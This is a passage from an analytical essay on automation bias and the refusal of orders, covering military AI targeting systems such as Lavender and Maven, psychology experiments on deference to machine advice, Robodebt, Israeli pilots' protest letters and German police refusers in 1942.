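The automated warnings are a different case because a database cannot be intimidated, and commanders could ignore it without facing anyone. An authority gradient would matter only if someone on their staff saw the warnings, thought the lists should wait, and said nothing because the commanders were in a hurry. The press reports mention no one who did this, but someone who was afraid to object would not appear in them.

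Doubts can also weaken as people pass them on. An analyst might report "this is a school", a supervisor might pass on "possible civilian use", and the commander might hear "some uncertainty about the site". Deference could cause this, if each person softens the message for their superior, but so could ordinary summarising by busy people who don't fear their superiors. Sometimes the message is lost entirely, as apparently happened aboard USS Sides to the sailors' report of a pilgrim flight.

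A warning can also arrive too late because the facts emerged late or the relay was slow, and neither has much to do with rank. But a steep authority gradient can also delay a warning, as it did for the copilot who double-checked everything before he would mention an altitude error to his captain. Investigators would need to know when the junior analyst first had the doubt as well as when he or she voiced it.

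No published account suggests that the Minab analyst had a veto. The analyst could record what the building was, but the target stayed on the list and no one was required to respond. The system did require a senior officer's consent, and the commanders who could give it were under pressure to produce target lists quickly.

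## Do people challenge an automated recommendation?

People sometimes challenge an automated recommendation. In one flight simulation, students followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges contradicted them. In a more recent experiment, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice from an AI system only about 8% of the time. People seem to resist a machine more when they can check its advice and trust their own judgement. But neither experiment included a commander who wanted the advice followed, as a real approver might have.

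### Following the machine and missing what it misses

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a wrong instruction from a machine (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). For example, an approver makes a commission error by consenting to a strike on a house that a program has wrongly labelled a command post, and an omission error by overlooking the school next door because the program gave no warning.

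The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both errors in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

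The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

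Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so some may have been excusing their mistakes.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable did not significantly improve performance. Holding approvers responsible for every mistake may therefore do little to make them check. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared, so an inquiry should not rely on an approver's memory of what they checked.

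### A second crew member and a reminder to verify

Skitka's group also tested whether a second person helps, with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems. In their journal article on crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and individuals were equally prone to both kinds of error. The multiplication may have distracted the co-pilots, but a real second approver would probably have other work too.

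A parallel study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors. It did not test any pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot helped.

Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction significantly reduced their errors. Students who were told about automation bias made 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Learning about the bias did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because nothing on the screen prompts a person to look for an event that the machine has missed. If approvers behave like these students, making them tick a box to confirm they have verified a target will achieve little.

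### When wrong recommendations are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. People tend to stop searching sooner after seeing many images with nothing to find.

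An approver is therefore more likely to miss any given error if the program is usually right. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 recommendations. The approver would miss 35 errors if 500 recommendations were wrong (7%), and three if ten were wrong (30%). The more accurate program would still be much safer. Judging an intelligence file is not much like spotting a tool in a picture, so the real rates could be very different. But there is some evidence that the pattern applies to decision aids. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

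### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 558 people in two experiments to play the operator of an armed drone. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that errors could kill children. The robot told participants it could make mistakes, but they did not know its opinions were random.

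When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. This lowered their accuracy in these cases from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates.

It can be reasonable to change an answer that is little better than a guess when a partner who seems intelligent disagrees with it. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, could not look at the symbol again and never learned whether the robot had been right. An approver who sees only a name and a score on a screen would have just as little information.

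The robot also dissuaded people from killing more easily than it persuaded them to kill. Participants who had first identified enemies were more likely to change their minds than those who had first identified civilians.

### A task that people could check

People deferred to advice less often when they could compare it with a picture. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

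Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, a much lower rate than in the drone experiments. However, that rate includes cases where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, which would have been about half of them. If hardly anyone changed an answer in those cases, participants changed about 46% of their answers when the advice disagreed.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. The differences are small, though, and changing an answer was often right.

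Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets followed the advice in about 8% of trials and the comparison group in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count trials in which the AI was right.

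The researchers think the cadets' military and AI training may explain their better judgement. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the cadets and the public could also explain it. The cadets answered three years after the public, and they were much better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), so they had more reason to trust themselves. They were also not yet officers, so the result may not apply to serving officers.

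The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably misleading. The advice was random, so it should have contradicted about half of people's first answers, yet the comparison covers 516 cadet trials, nearly every trial with AI advice and a clear picture. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with was counted as rejecting the advice.

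### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study closest to a real approver's job is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

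This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they would catch a bad recommendation, because they could trust both the machine and the intelligence officers too much. More detail makes people more willing to rely on AI, but that is an improvement only if the detail helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations did promote more thoughtful evaluation.

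Simulations of lethal-force decisions, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, also suggest that people sometimes disregard information from an AI system. The danger is that they will ignore a correct warning, as the crew of USS Vincennes did when their computer showed the airliner climbing.

### The machine or the commander behind it?

An approver might accept a recommendation because the machine seems to know more, or because a superior wants it accepted. Most of these experiments address only the first reason. In the cadet experiment, advice had about the same effect whether it came from an AI or a human analyst. But cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested. They seem to have responded to signs of competence rather than to whether the adviser was a machine.

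Holbrook's participants behaved similarly. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their minds more often. The rate was almost as high with a machine that only displayed text (65%) as with a talking humanoid (68%). Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people trusted the robot's competence and were not simply deferring to authority. But participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it as intelligent to justify having changed their minds.

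Authority gradients depend partly on perceived expertise, so one can exist between a person and a machine. But a program cannot end anyone's career, so showing approvers examples of its mistakes might be enough to make them challenge it. This would not help an approver who already doubts the program and is afraid of the commander.

To separate the two reasons, researchers would have to give people the same recommendation with and without a commander who wanted it approved. None of the experiments here did that. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions without any superior urging them to, so automation bias does not require a commander. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They would blame the organisation for the resulting errors rather than the operator's bias, and they suggest studying this with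 teams in a laboratory.

### Twenty seconds for Lavender

*Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) recounts an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to a summary in CIGI's *AI at War*, Lavender used data such as people's behaviour and social networks to estimate how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians. Approvals often took less than 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%.

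If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could have worked through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The Israeli army denies that AI makes its targeting decisions and says trained people make them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. In a statement quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the army calls its information systems "merely tools for analysts". Neither statement establishes how long approvals took, since both could be true even if a trained person approved each target in 20 seconds.

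In a footnote citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, an approver who objected that the evidence was too weak would have been challenging the commanders' policy as well as the program's output. Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders may have accepted weak evidence and approvers may also have rushed.

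One of Schneier's readers noticed that *Black Box Warfare* repeats the claim about 20-second approvals even though its participants were wary of AI. The reader wondered whether the participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Soldiers who distrust a program in an experiment might still approve its targets quickly in a war if their superiors expected them to.

In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If he is right, approving targets was useful to the military whether or not anybody checked them carefully.

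Shereshevsky worries that AI targeting systems could lead to more destruction even when their recommendations are correct. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to attack every one. He imagines a human team that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. An approver who may ask only whether each target is lawful would have no grounds to refuse any of them, although the total destruction could be far greater. He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies would cause less destruction without such systems.

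### The pace of Maven in Iran

US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count that Klare cites. He quotes a Pentagon official who said commanders using Maven can identify a target, choose how to attack it and carry out the attack "all from one system". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decisions.

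None of this shows how long anyone spent checking each target. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that AI has apparently let about 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues attribute a similar comparison to the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026, so the comparison may not describe the staff who reviewed targets in Iran.

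The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers. If each reviewer worked 12 hours, 20 people would have had about 14 minutes for each of the roughly 1,000 targets reported for the first day, and 200 people would have had almost two and a half hours. The military had also chosen some targets before the war. The pace is a good reason to ask how carefully people checked, but it doesn't prove that they were careless.

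Several specialists normally handle a target before a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists intelligence staff who compile the target and no-strike lists, a "weaponeer" who matches targets with munitions, a lawyer who advises the commander, and planners. Each could notice an error, but may also assume that somebody else has checked. According to the article, Maven let this process move faster than people could validate it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

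Tech Brew also reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. If it still made that many errors, they would be too common for the prevalence effect to be the main worry. But the tests covered recognising things like trucks, not deciding whom to attack, and the system may have improved since.

### Staff who challenged Robodebt

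In Australia's Robodebt scheme, front-line staff challenged an automated system, but the government kept it running. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme used tax records to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided this income evenly across the fortnights.

If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system could then treat legitimate benefits as a debt, and the person had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

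Compliance officers used to investigate such discrepancies before claiming a debt. The automated scheme removed much of this work and many of their chances to stop a wrong claim. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the system was claiming money people did not owe. She also wrote to the head of her department, but the scheme continued.

A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income did not comply with the law. The Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent by early 2017. The government kept the scheme, attacked its critics and maintained that the system had not changed.

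Automation bias does not explain Taylor's case, because she noticed the errors and said so. Her superiors had already heard the objection, so repeating it was unlikely to change their minds, and refusing to work on a case would not have stopped the system from claiming other debts. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, as it conceded a recipient's case in the Federal Court. By then it had claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

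## When do pilots and reservists refuse together?

Israeli pilots and reservists have refused together when they had time to organise, skills that were hard to replace and a form of service they could leave. Their refusals attracted a lot of attention, but none clearly stopped what the signatories objected to. The military dismissed small groups of signatories but was more cautious in 2023, when more than a thousand air force reservists threatened to stop volunteering.

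People who sign a protest letter may be refusing certain missions, ending their voluntary service, or only asking the government to change its policy. Those who only ask for a change and keep serving have not refused, although Israeli leaders have sometimes called such appeals refusal.

| Letter | Signatories | What they did | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force, 2003 | 27, nine of them still on active duty | Refused to attack populated Palestinian areas | Dismissal |
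| Unit 8200, 2014 | 43 veterans and reservists | Refused intelligence work against Palestinians | Dismissal |
| Air force, July 2023 | 1,142 reservists | Threatened to stop volunteering | No mass dismissal |
| Air force, April 2025 | Nearly 1,000, about 60 of them active reservists | Called for a hostage deal, even if it meant halting the war | Dismissal of active reservists |

### Pilots who would not bomb cities

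In September 2003, during a Palestinian uprising, 27 Israeli pilots wrote to the air force commander, Major General Dan Halutz, saying they would no longer attack Palestinian population centres. Palestinian medical officials estimated that three years of raids on militants had killed about 140 of them and more than 100 bystanders, according to CBS News' *Some Israeli Pilots Refuse Strikes*. The pilots called the orders "illegal and immoral" and also condemned Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza.

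For most of them, the turning point was a 2002 strike in which a one-ton bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, the leader of Hamas's military wing, along with an assistant and 14 civilians, nine of them children. Halutz said he felt the bombing was morally correct. *Israeli pilots' revolt ruffles feathers* (McGreal, 2003) quotes a captain who disagreed: "We refused to see it as an innocent mistake." Unlike most of the junior crew members in the cockpit cases, these pilots were refusing something their commander meant to do.

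Halutz grounded the nine signatories still on active duty, as well as several flight instructors. JTA's *Israeli pilots just say no and join conscientious objectors* reports that the nine could avoid suspension only by recanting publicly. More than 30 pilots eventually endorsed the letter, but four retracted, including one whom the airline El Al had threatened to fire and another who had lost his civilian job. The air force discharged the dissenters, who demanded reinstatement and threatened to go to the Supreme Court, according to TIME's *Ariel Sharon's Pilot Problem*.

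The strikes continued, and in October missiles aimed at a car in Gaza's Nuseirat refugee camp killed 14 civilians. Halutz had pointed out that the signatories were a handful among thousands of pilots. McGreal describes the signatories as flying Black Hawk helicopters and F-16s, whereas Apache helicopters carried out most of the strikes. Dozens of Apache pilots reportedly took their doubts to their wing commander without refusing orders, and some complained of bad intelligence that could endanger civilians.

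### Intelligence reservists who stopped listening

In September 2014, weeks after a 50-day war in Gaza, 43 people who had served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, signed a letter refusing to take part in its work against Palestinians. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014) describes the signatories as veterans and active reservists. Greenberg, in *Israel Intelligence Reservists Say They'll No Longer Spy On Palestinians*, counts only 27 reservists among them, so some of the others may have had no remaining duty to refuse.

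Their role was closer to an approver's than a pilot's is, because they supplied information that other people acted on. The unit's eavesdropping helped set up air strikes, according to Jewish Journal. But the signatories objected to more than strikes, writing that the intelligence "harms innocents and is used for political persecution" (St. Louis Jewish Light, *IDF dismisses reservist signers of refusal letter*, 2015).

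The intelligence reservists who signed the refusal letter found few allies. The spokesman for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said the letter exploited military service for politics, and other reservists condemned it too, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014). The leader of the opposition also condemned it, as Kohen and Lis (2014) report in *Herzog Rebukes 'Call for Insubordination' by Intel Reservists*. In January 2015 the unit's commander barred all 43 signatories.

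Waters (2019) writes in *An International Right to Privacy* that the letter led to weeks of coverage but that "seemingly no change was brought about". Waters is right to say "seemingly", because outsiders would struggle to detect a change in a secret unit.

### A threat to stop volunteering

The 2023 protest was much larger, but it was about the Netanyahu government's plan to limit the power of the courts, not an order to harm anyone. The plan's first law would stop judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. On 21 July, 1,142 air force reservists threatened to stop volunteering if the government went ahead. They included 235 fighter pilots and 89 helicopter pilots, according to *Israel's Netanyahu faces crisis as some military reservists suspend service* (Friling, 2023). *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy* (Monash Lens) reports that about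 10,000 reservists across the military had made similar threats by the next day. Parliament passed the law on 24 July.

The threat was serious because the air force relies on reservists who volunteer. Most Israeli reservists receive a formal order to serve for several days a year. Pilots and members of other top units train and fly more often, largely as volunteers, according to The Times of Israel's *Special intel vets plead to halt overhaul, stop attacks on IDF*. Air force veterans say these volunteers make up about half the crews on combat sorties, Cyprus Mail's *Israeli Air Force reservists threaten to stop volunteering over judicial overhaul* (2023) reports. The military published no figures on how many reservists stayed away.

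Netanyahu criticised the army's handling of the reservists in public but reportedly opposed dismissing them in private. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, recently told bereaved families that he had asked Netanyahu whether to dismiss all the refusers. The Jerusalem Post's *Halevi* gives the answer as he recalled it: "Absolutely not! It will bring a bigger wave; don't do it." This is Halevi's account of a private conversation, and he has his own record to defend, since Hamas attacked Israel while he was in command. But the answer makes sense, because the army would lose the reservists it dismissed just as if they had carried out their threat to leave.

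The reservists may have had more influence earlier that year. In March, Netanyahu announced that he was firing his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, who had warned that the political rift was spreading into the military and called for a halt to the legislation. After mass demonstrations and a general strike, Netanyahu paused the legislation. Unrest among reservists had helped to prompt Gallant's warning, but the demonstrations and strike might have led Netanyahu to pause the legislation anyway. The government returned to it in the summer, and the Supreme Court struck down the July law in January 2024.

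### A letter that may not have been a refusal

On 10 April 2025, nearly 1,000 retired and reservist airmen called on the Israeli government to free the hostages in Gaza even if that meant halting the war. They wrote that the war mainly served "personal and political interests", according to Reuters' *Fighter pilots call on Israel to prioritise release of Gaza hostages* (2025). The military said only about 60 of them were active reservists, as The Week's *Israel dismisses Air Force reservists over Gaza war protest letter* (2025) reports. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, and the air force commander, Tomer Bar, ordered those active reservists dismissed.

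I would call the letter a public challenge rather than a refusal, though the military dismissed people over it as if they had refused. An army official objected that reservists were exploiting their status "while simultaneously participating in the fighting", according to PBS's *Israel's military says air force reservists who condemned Gaza war will be* (2025). If they were still taking part in the fighting, they had not refused to fight. Netanyahu nevertheless called the letter a refusal, "even if it's only hinted at", according to The Jewish Chronicle.

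Ynetnews' *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed* reports that several dozen active reservists took their names off the letter after talking to their commanders. Thousands of people from other units then signed petitions in support, according to *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter* (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025). Army sources told The Jewish Independent that the dismissals had encouraged more reservists to sign (*Thousands of Israeli soldiers call for end to war in Gaza*). About 94% of the original signatories were not active reservists, so the military could not dismiss them.

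In August, hundreds of retired pilots rallied outside the defence ministry against the war in Gaza, as Michigan Public's *Hundreds of retired air force officers protest Israel's war in Gaza* (2025) describes.

The government has since taken a harder line. In July 2026 Omri Ronen, a leader of the protest group Brothers and Sisters in Arms, said he would refuse reserve duty as a political protest. Defence Minister Israel Katz barred him from serving and promised "zero tolerance for refusal", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Omri Ronen banned from IDF reserve service by defense minister*. The following month, hundreds of reservists petitioned the chief of staff to act against settler violence in the West Bank but did not refuse to serve, as Ganot (2026) reports in *Hundreds of IDF reservists urge IDF chief to 'root out Jewish terrorism'*.

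### Did the letters change policy?

The best evidence that the letters influenced Ariel Sharon's decision to withdraw from Gaza comes from Dov Weisglass, senior adviser to Sharon, who was prime minister in 2003. In *The Big Freeze*, Weisglass told Shavit in 2004 that Sharon's reasons included the letters from pilots, officers and commandos, whom he called "really our finest young people". The other reasons he gave were international pressure, a stagnant economy and broad support for the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial peace plan.

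Weisglass knew Sharon's thinking, but he grouped several letters together and did not indicate that any one of these pressures was decisive. Sharon might well have withdrawn without pressure from the pilots. He also did not do quite what they had called for, which was to end the occupation. Weisglass did not deny that the main achievement of the Gaza plan was to freeze the peace process.

Publicity is much easier to establish, but it depends partly on luck. The Forward's *Rhetoric escalates over pilots rebellion* notes that the 2003 letter appeared during a lull in security news, so the media could concentrate on it. The same letter might have received far less attention during a week of suicide bombings.

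Looking only at letters also misses people who refuse quietly. Many reservists reportedly did not show up for duty during the Gaza war, although DW says the exact figures are unknown. Some may have been refusing on principle and others exhausted. A reservist who stays at home risks less than one who signs a letter, but gives colleagues no reason to join in.

### Are such letters legitimate?

Critics make three main objections: the letters drag the army into politics, weaken the country's defence, and give an elite a way to overrule an elected government. All three apply most strongly to the 2023 letters. Pilots can threaten to ground much of the air force, which gives them more leverage than other voters who dislike the same law.

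Some evidence supports the objection about defence. Avraham (2026), in *האזהרות שלא פורסמו* ("The Warnings That Were Not Published"), reports that the head of research in military intelligence warned Netanyahu in July 2023 that Israel's internal crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to take risks. A week later Halevi sent a similar warning. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "It's not us!" and said the military should talk to the people "at Kaplan", the Tel Aviv street where opponents of the legislation gathered. But the intelligence warning concerned the whole political crisis, which the government had helped to create, so it cannot show how much harm the reservists did.

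Other groups can use the same pressure for opposing goals. My Jewish Learning's *Refusal to Serve* explains that some religious Israelis argue soldiers must disobey orders to evacuate settlements because religious law takes priority over democratic decisions. In June 2026, religious academies whose students combine study with military service threatened to freeze enlistment over women's service in combat units. Walla's *ההתנצלות הסתיימה* (2026) ("The Apology Is Over") reports that 257 women reserve officers urged the army not to give in. Anyone who defends the pilots' 2023 threat but opposes the academies' threat needs a reason other than preferring the pilots' politics.

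The 2003 signatories had several replies. Lieutenant Colonel Avner Raanan, who had won one of Israel's highest decorations, told McGreal that the air force commander had praised the settlements in uniform at a party convention. In his view, the army let officers be political as long as they agreed with the government. Another signatory said he could not separate the strikes from the occupation, because he thought the occupation had caused the attacks that prompted the strikes. He also said the signatories were not pacifists.

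Raanan's complaint about double standards is fair, but it does not show that political letters are harmless. The signatories' better argument is that a soldier should not carry out an unlawful order, whoever won the election. That would justify refusing to drop a bomb if the strike was unlawful. Halutz denied that it was, and met groups of pilots to tell them that targeted killings were not a war crime. The argument does not cover the 2023 threat, because nobody had ordered those reservists to do anything unlawful. They could reply that a volunteer is free to stop, and that the government was removing a check on its own power. But when 1,142 people announce that they will stop on the same condition, they are bargaining as well as exercising that freedom.

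### What a junior approver would lack

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from protesting inside it, and Reggev applies the distinction to Israeli objectors. A protest has more force when the organisation believes the protesters will leave and cannot easily be replaced. The 2023 airmen met both conditions. The 43 Unit 8200 signatories also had rare skills, but their unit was very large and could manage without them.

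An approver on shift may know a region or language well, but giving consent takes no rare skill if a supervisor can do it instead. The approver may also be a conscript or an employee who cannot just stop turning up. By 2003, dozens of ground-force reservists had been jailed for refusing duty in the West Bank and Gaza, whereas the pilots lost their posts.

The public standing of those who refuse also matters. Israelis hold pilots in very high regard, which made the 2003 letter hard to dismiss. Few people have heard of an approver, whose work is probably secret. The intelligence reservists attracted attention even though they stayed anonymous, but they could draw on their unit's reputation.

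The pilots also had time to organise, since about a year passed between the Shehadeh bombing and their letter. In JURIST's *From 'Zionist Dream' to Dissent* (2024), Yonatan Shapira, who helped to organise the letter, describes how they timed its release with a newspaper and television. An approver with 20 seconds for each name, as some reportedly had with Lavender, cannot organise during a shift. Approvers could talk between shifts, but speaking publicly would be risky. According to KION, the IDF said in 2025 that it was impossible for someone to work a shift in an air force "pit", or command centre, and later express a lack of confidence in the mission.

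Experiments on allies suggest that knowing colleagues agree could matter most to an approver. It also has a practical benefit when consent from any one of several approvers is enough. Suppose a commander can ask ten approvers in turn, and each would independently refuse a certain strike 80% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the commander gets consent about 89% of the time. An agreement to refuse such strikes could make the 11% much higher, but it fails if even one of the ten gives in. In 2025, Israeli commanders persuaded several dozen reservists to withdraw their names within days.

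## Does evidence from cockpits apply to refusing political violence?

Evidence from cockpits applies only partly to refusing political violence. If a commander is about to hit the wrong target by mistake, a junior's objection can work as it does in a cockpit, because neither of them wants the error. If the commander means to use force against political opponents or protesters, the objection gives him no reason to stop, and cockpit studies offer little evidence about whether the junior will refuse. Historical cases are a better guide. In one of the best-documented cases, a German commander let some of his men opt out of a massacre in 1942, and most of the unit took part.

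### The argument against applying it

The argument has four premises:

1. A first officer who lets an error pass may die with the captain, so the first officer has a strong motive to object.
2. The captain also wants to land safely, so a captain who understands the objection has good reason to act on it.
3. CRM training removes obstacles, such as deference and vague wording, between people who want the same thing. It cannot give anyone a motive to oppose what a superior wants.
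4. A superior who orders force against protesters wants the very thing the junior objects to. The order does not endanger the junior, but refusing it might.

If all four premises are true, cockpit studies cannot show whether juniors would refuse such an order, and training them like pilots would not make them refuse. The premises about the superior's aims are stronger than the one about danger.

### Danger as a motive

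Noort and colleagues expected crews in mortal danger to speak up more than participants in other kinds of study, who had voiced about 44% of their concerns. Somebody spoke up before nearly all of the accidents, but that is a count of flights rather than concerns, so it does not show that danger made anyone bolder.

Sharing the danger did not prevent these accidents either. Captains can face death alongside their juniors and still fail to act on a warning in time. The Empire Airlines first officer's own life was at risk when she asked about going around, but she dropped the subject after one refusal. However, accident recordings leave out any flights that a warning saved.

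In the surgery trial, most medical students whose surgeon had invited their opinions objected, even though they shared none of the patient's danger. People can evidently object without fearing for their lives. But those students wanted the same result as the surgeon, whereas most residents in the transfusion trial carried out an order that looked deliberate. This suggests that a shared aim matters more than shared danger, although the two trials differed in other ways.

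The percentages of people who objected in cockpits, operating theatres and firing squads should not be ranked against each other, because the studies counted different acts. To count as objecting, a student in the surgery trial had to speak up and not cut, a flight crew only had to mention a hazard, and a policeman only had to avoid the firing squad, whether or not he said anything.

### Conscience as a motive

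People sometimes refuse to harm others even when refusing seems more dangerous than obeying. *Those Who Said "No!"* (Kitterman, 1988) documents 85 cases in which Germans refused to take part in killing unarmed civilians or prisoners during the Second World War. German soldiers and police commonly believed they could be killed for refusing an order. In 23 cases the refusers cited conscience, religion or moral repugnance, and in 15 they considered the killings illegal. In 41 cases the records contain no reason.

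The belief about the penalty was wrong, at least for these men, because the regime executed none of them and very few suffered any other serious consequence. Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that Kitterman later raised his count to 135 cases, still without a death. The cases come mostly from postwar investigations and trials, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of men refused, but they show that a junior can have a motive to refuse without shared danger or a shared aim. The Israeli pilots who called certain strikes immoral are a more recent example.

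Refusing to take part often saved nobody. In 1941 an officer of the SD, the SS intelligence service, asked the police commander Bernhard Griese for men to help execute 365 Jews. Griese forbade his battalion to take part and travelled to his headquarters in Königsberg, which ruled that the SD would need a written order from Griese's commander. While he was travelling, the SD shot the Jews itself.

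Officers given the same order could respond very differently. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes how a German army battalion commander ordered three company commanders in October 1941 to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. One complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third evidently disliked the order and ignored it until it came in writing. He then told his first sergeant to conduct the shootings and retreated to his office, so his reluctance only changed who carried out the order.

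### The offer at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived in the Polish village of Józefów. Its orders were to send the young Jewish men to a work camp and shoot the other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and elderly people. Battalions of this kind had about 500 men, and most of the men in this one were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs what they did from postwar interrogations.

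The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he told his men that he disliked the orders but that they came from above. He then said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man came forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped out too. The men who stepped out would be 2% or 3% of a battalion of 500, but a higher percentage of the older men.

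More men got out of the shooting later. The captain of the first company refused several who asked for another assignment, but the first sergeant gave guard duty to others who asked him. Some lingered near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others shot one or more people and then could not go on, or deliberately missed, and officers excused them. One sergeant repeated the offer to his men before they joined the firing squads, and nobody accepted. By dusk the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

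One man who had not refused said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two who did refuse said they had businesses at home and did not care about promotion in the police. One of them, a reserve lieutenant, had asked for a different assignment the evening before and was later promoted in Hamburg. Another man who did not shoot got extra guard duty and no promotion. These deterrents were much like those that keep a first officer or a trainee doctor silent, even though the order was far worse.

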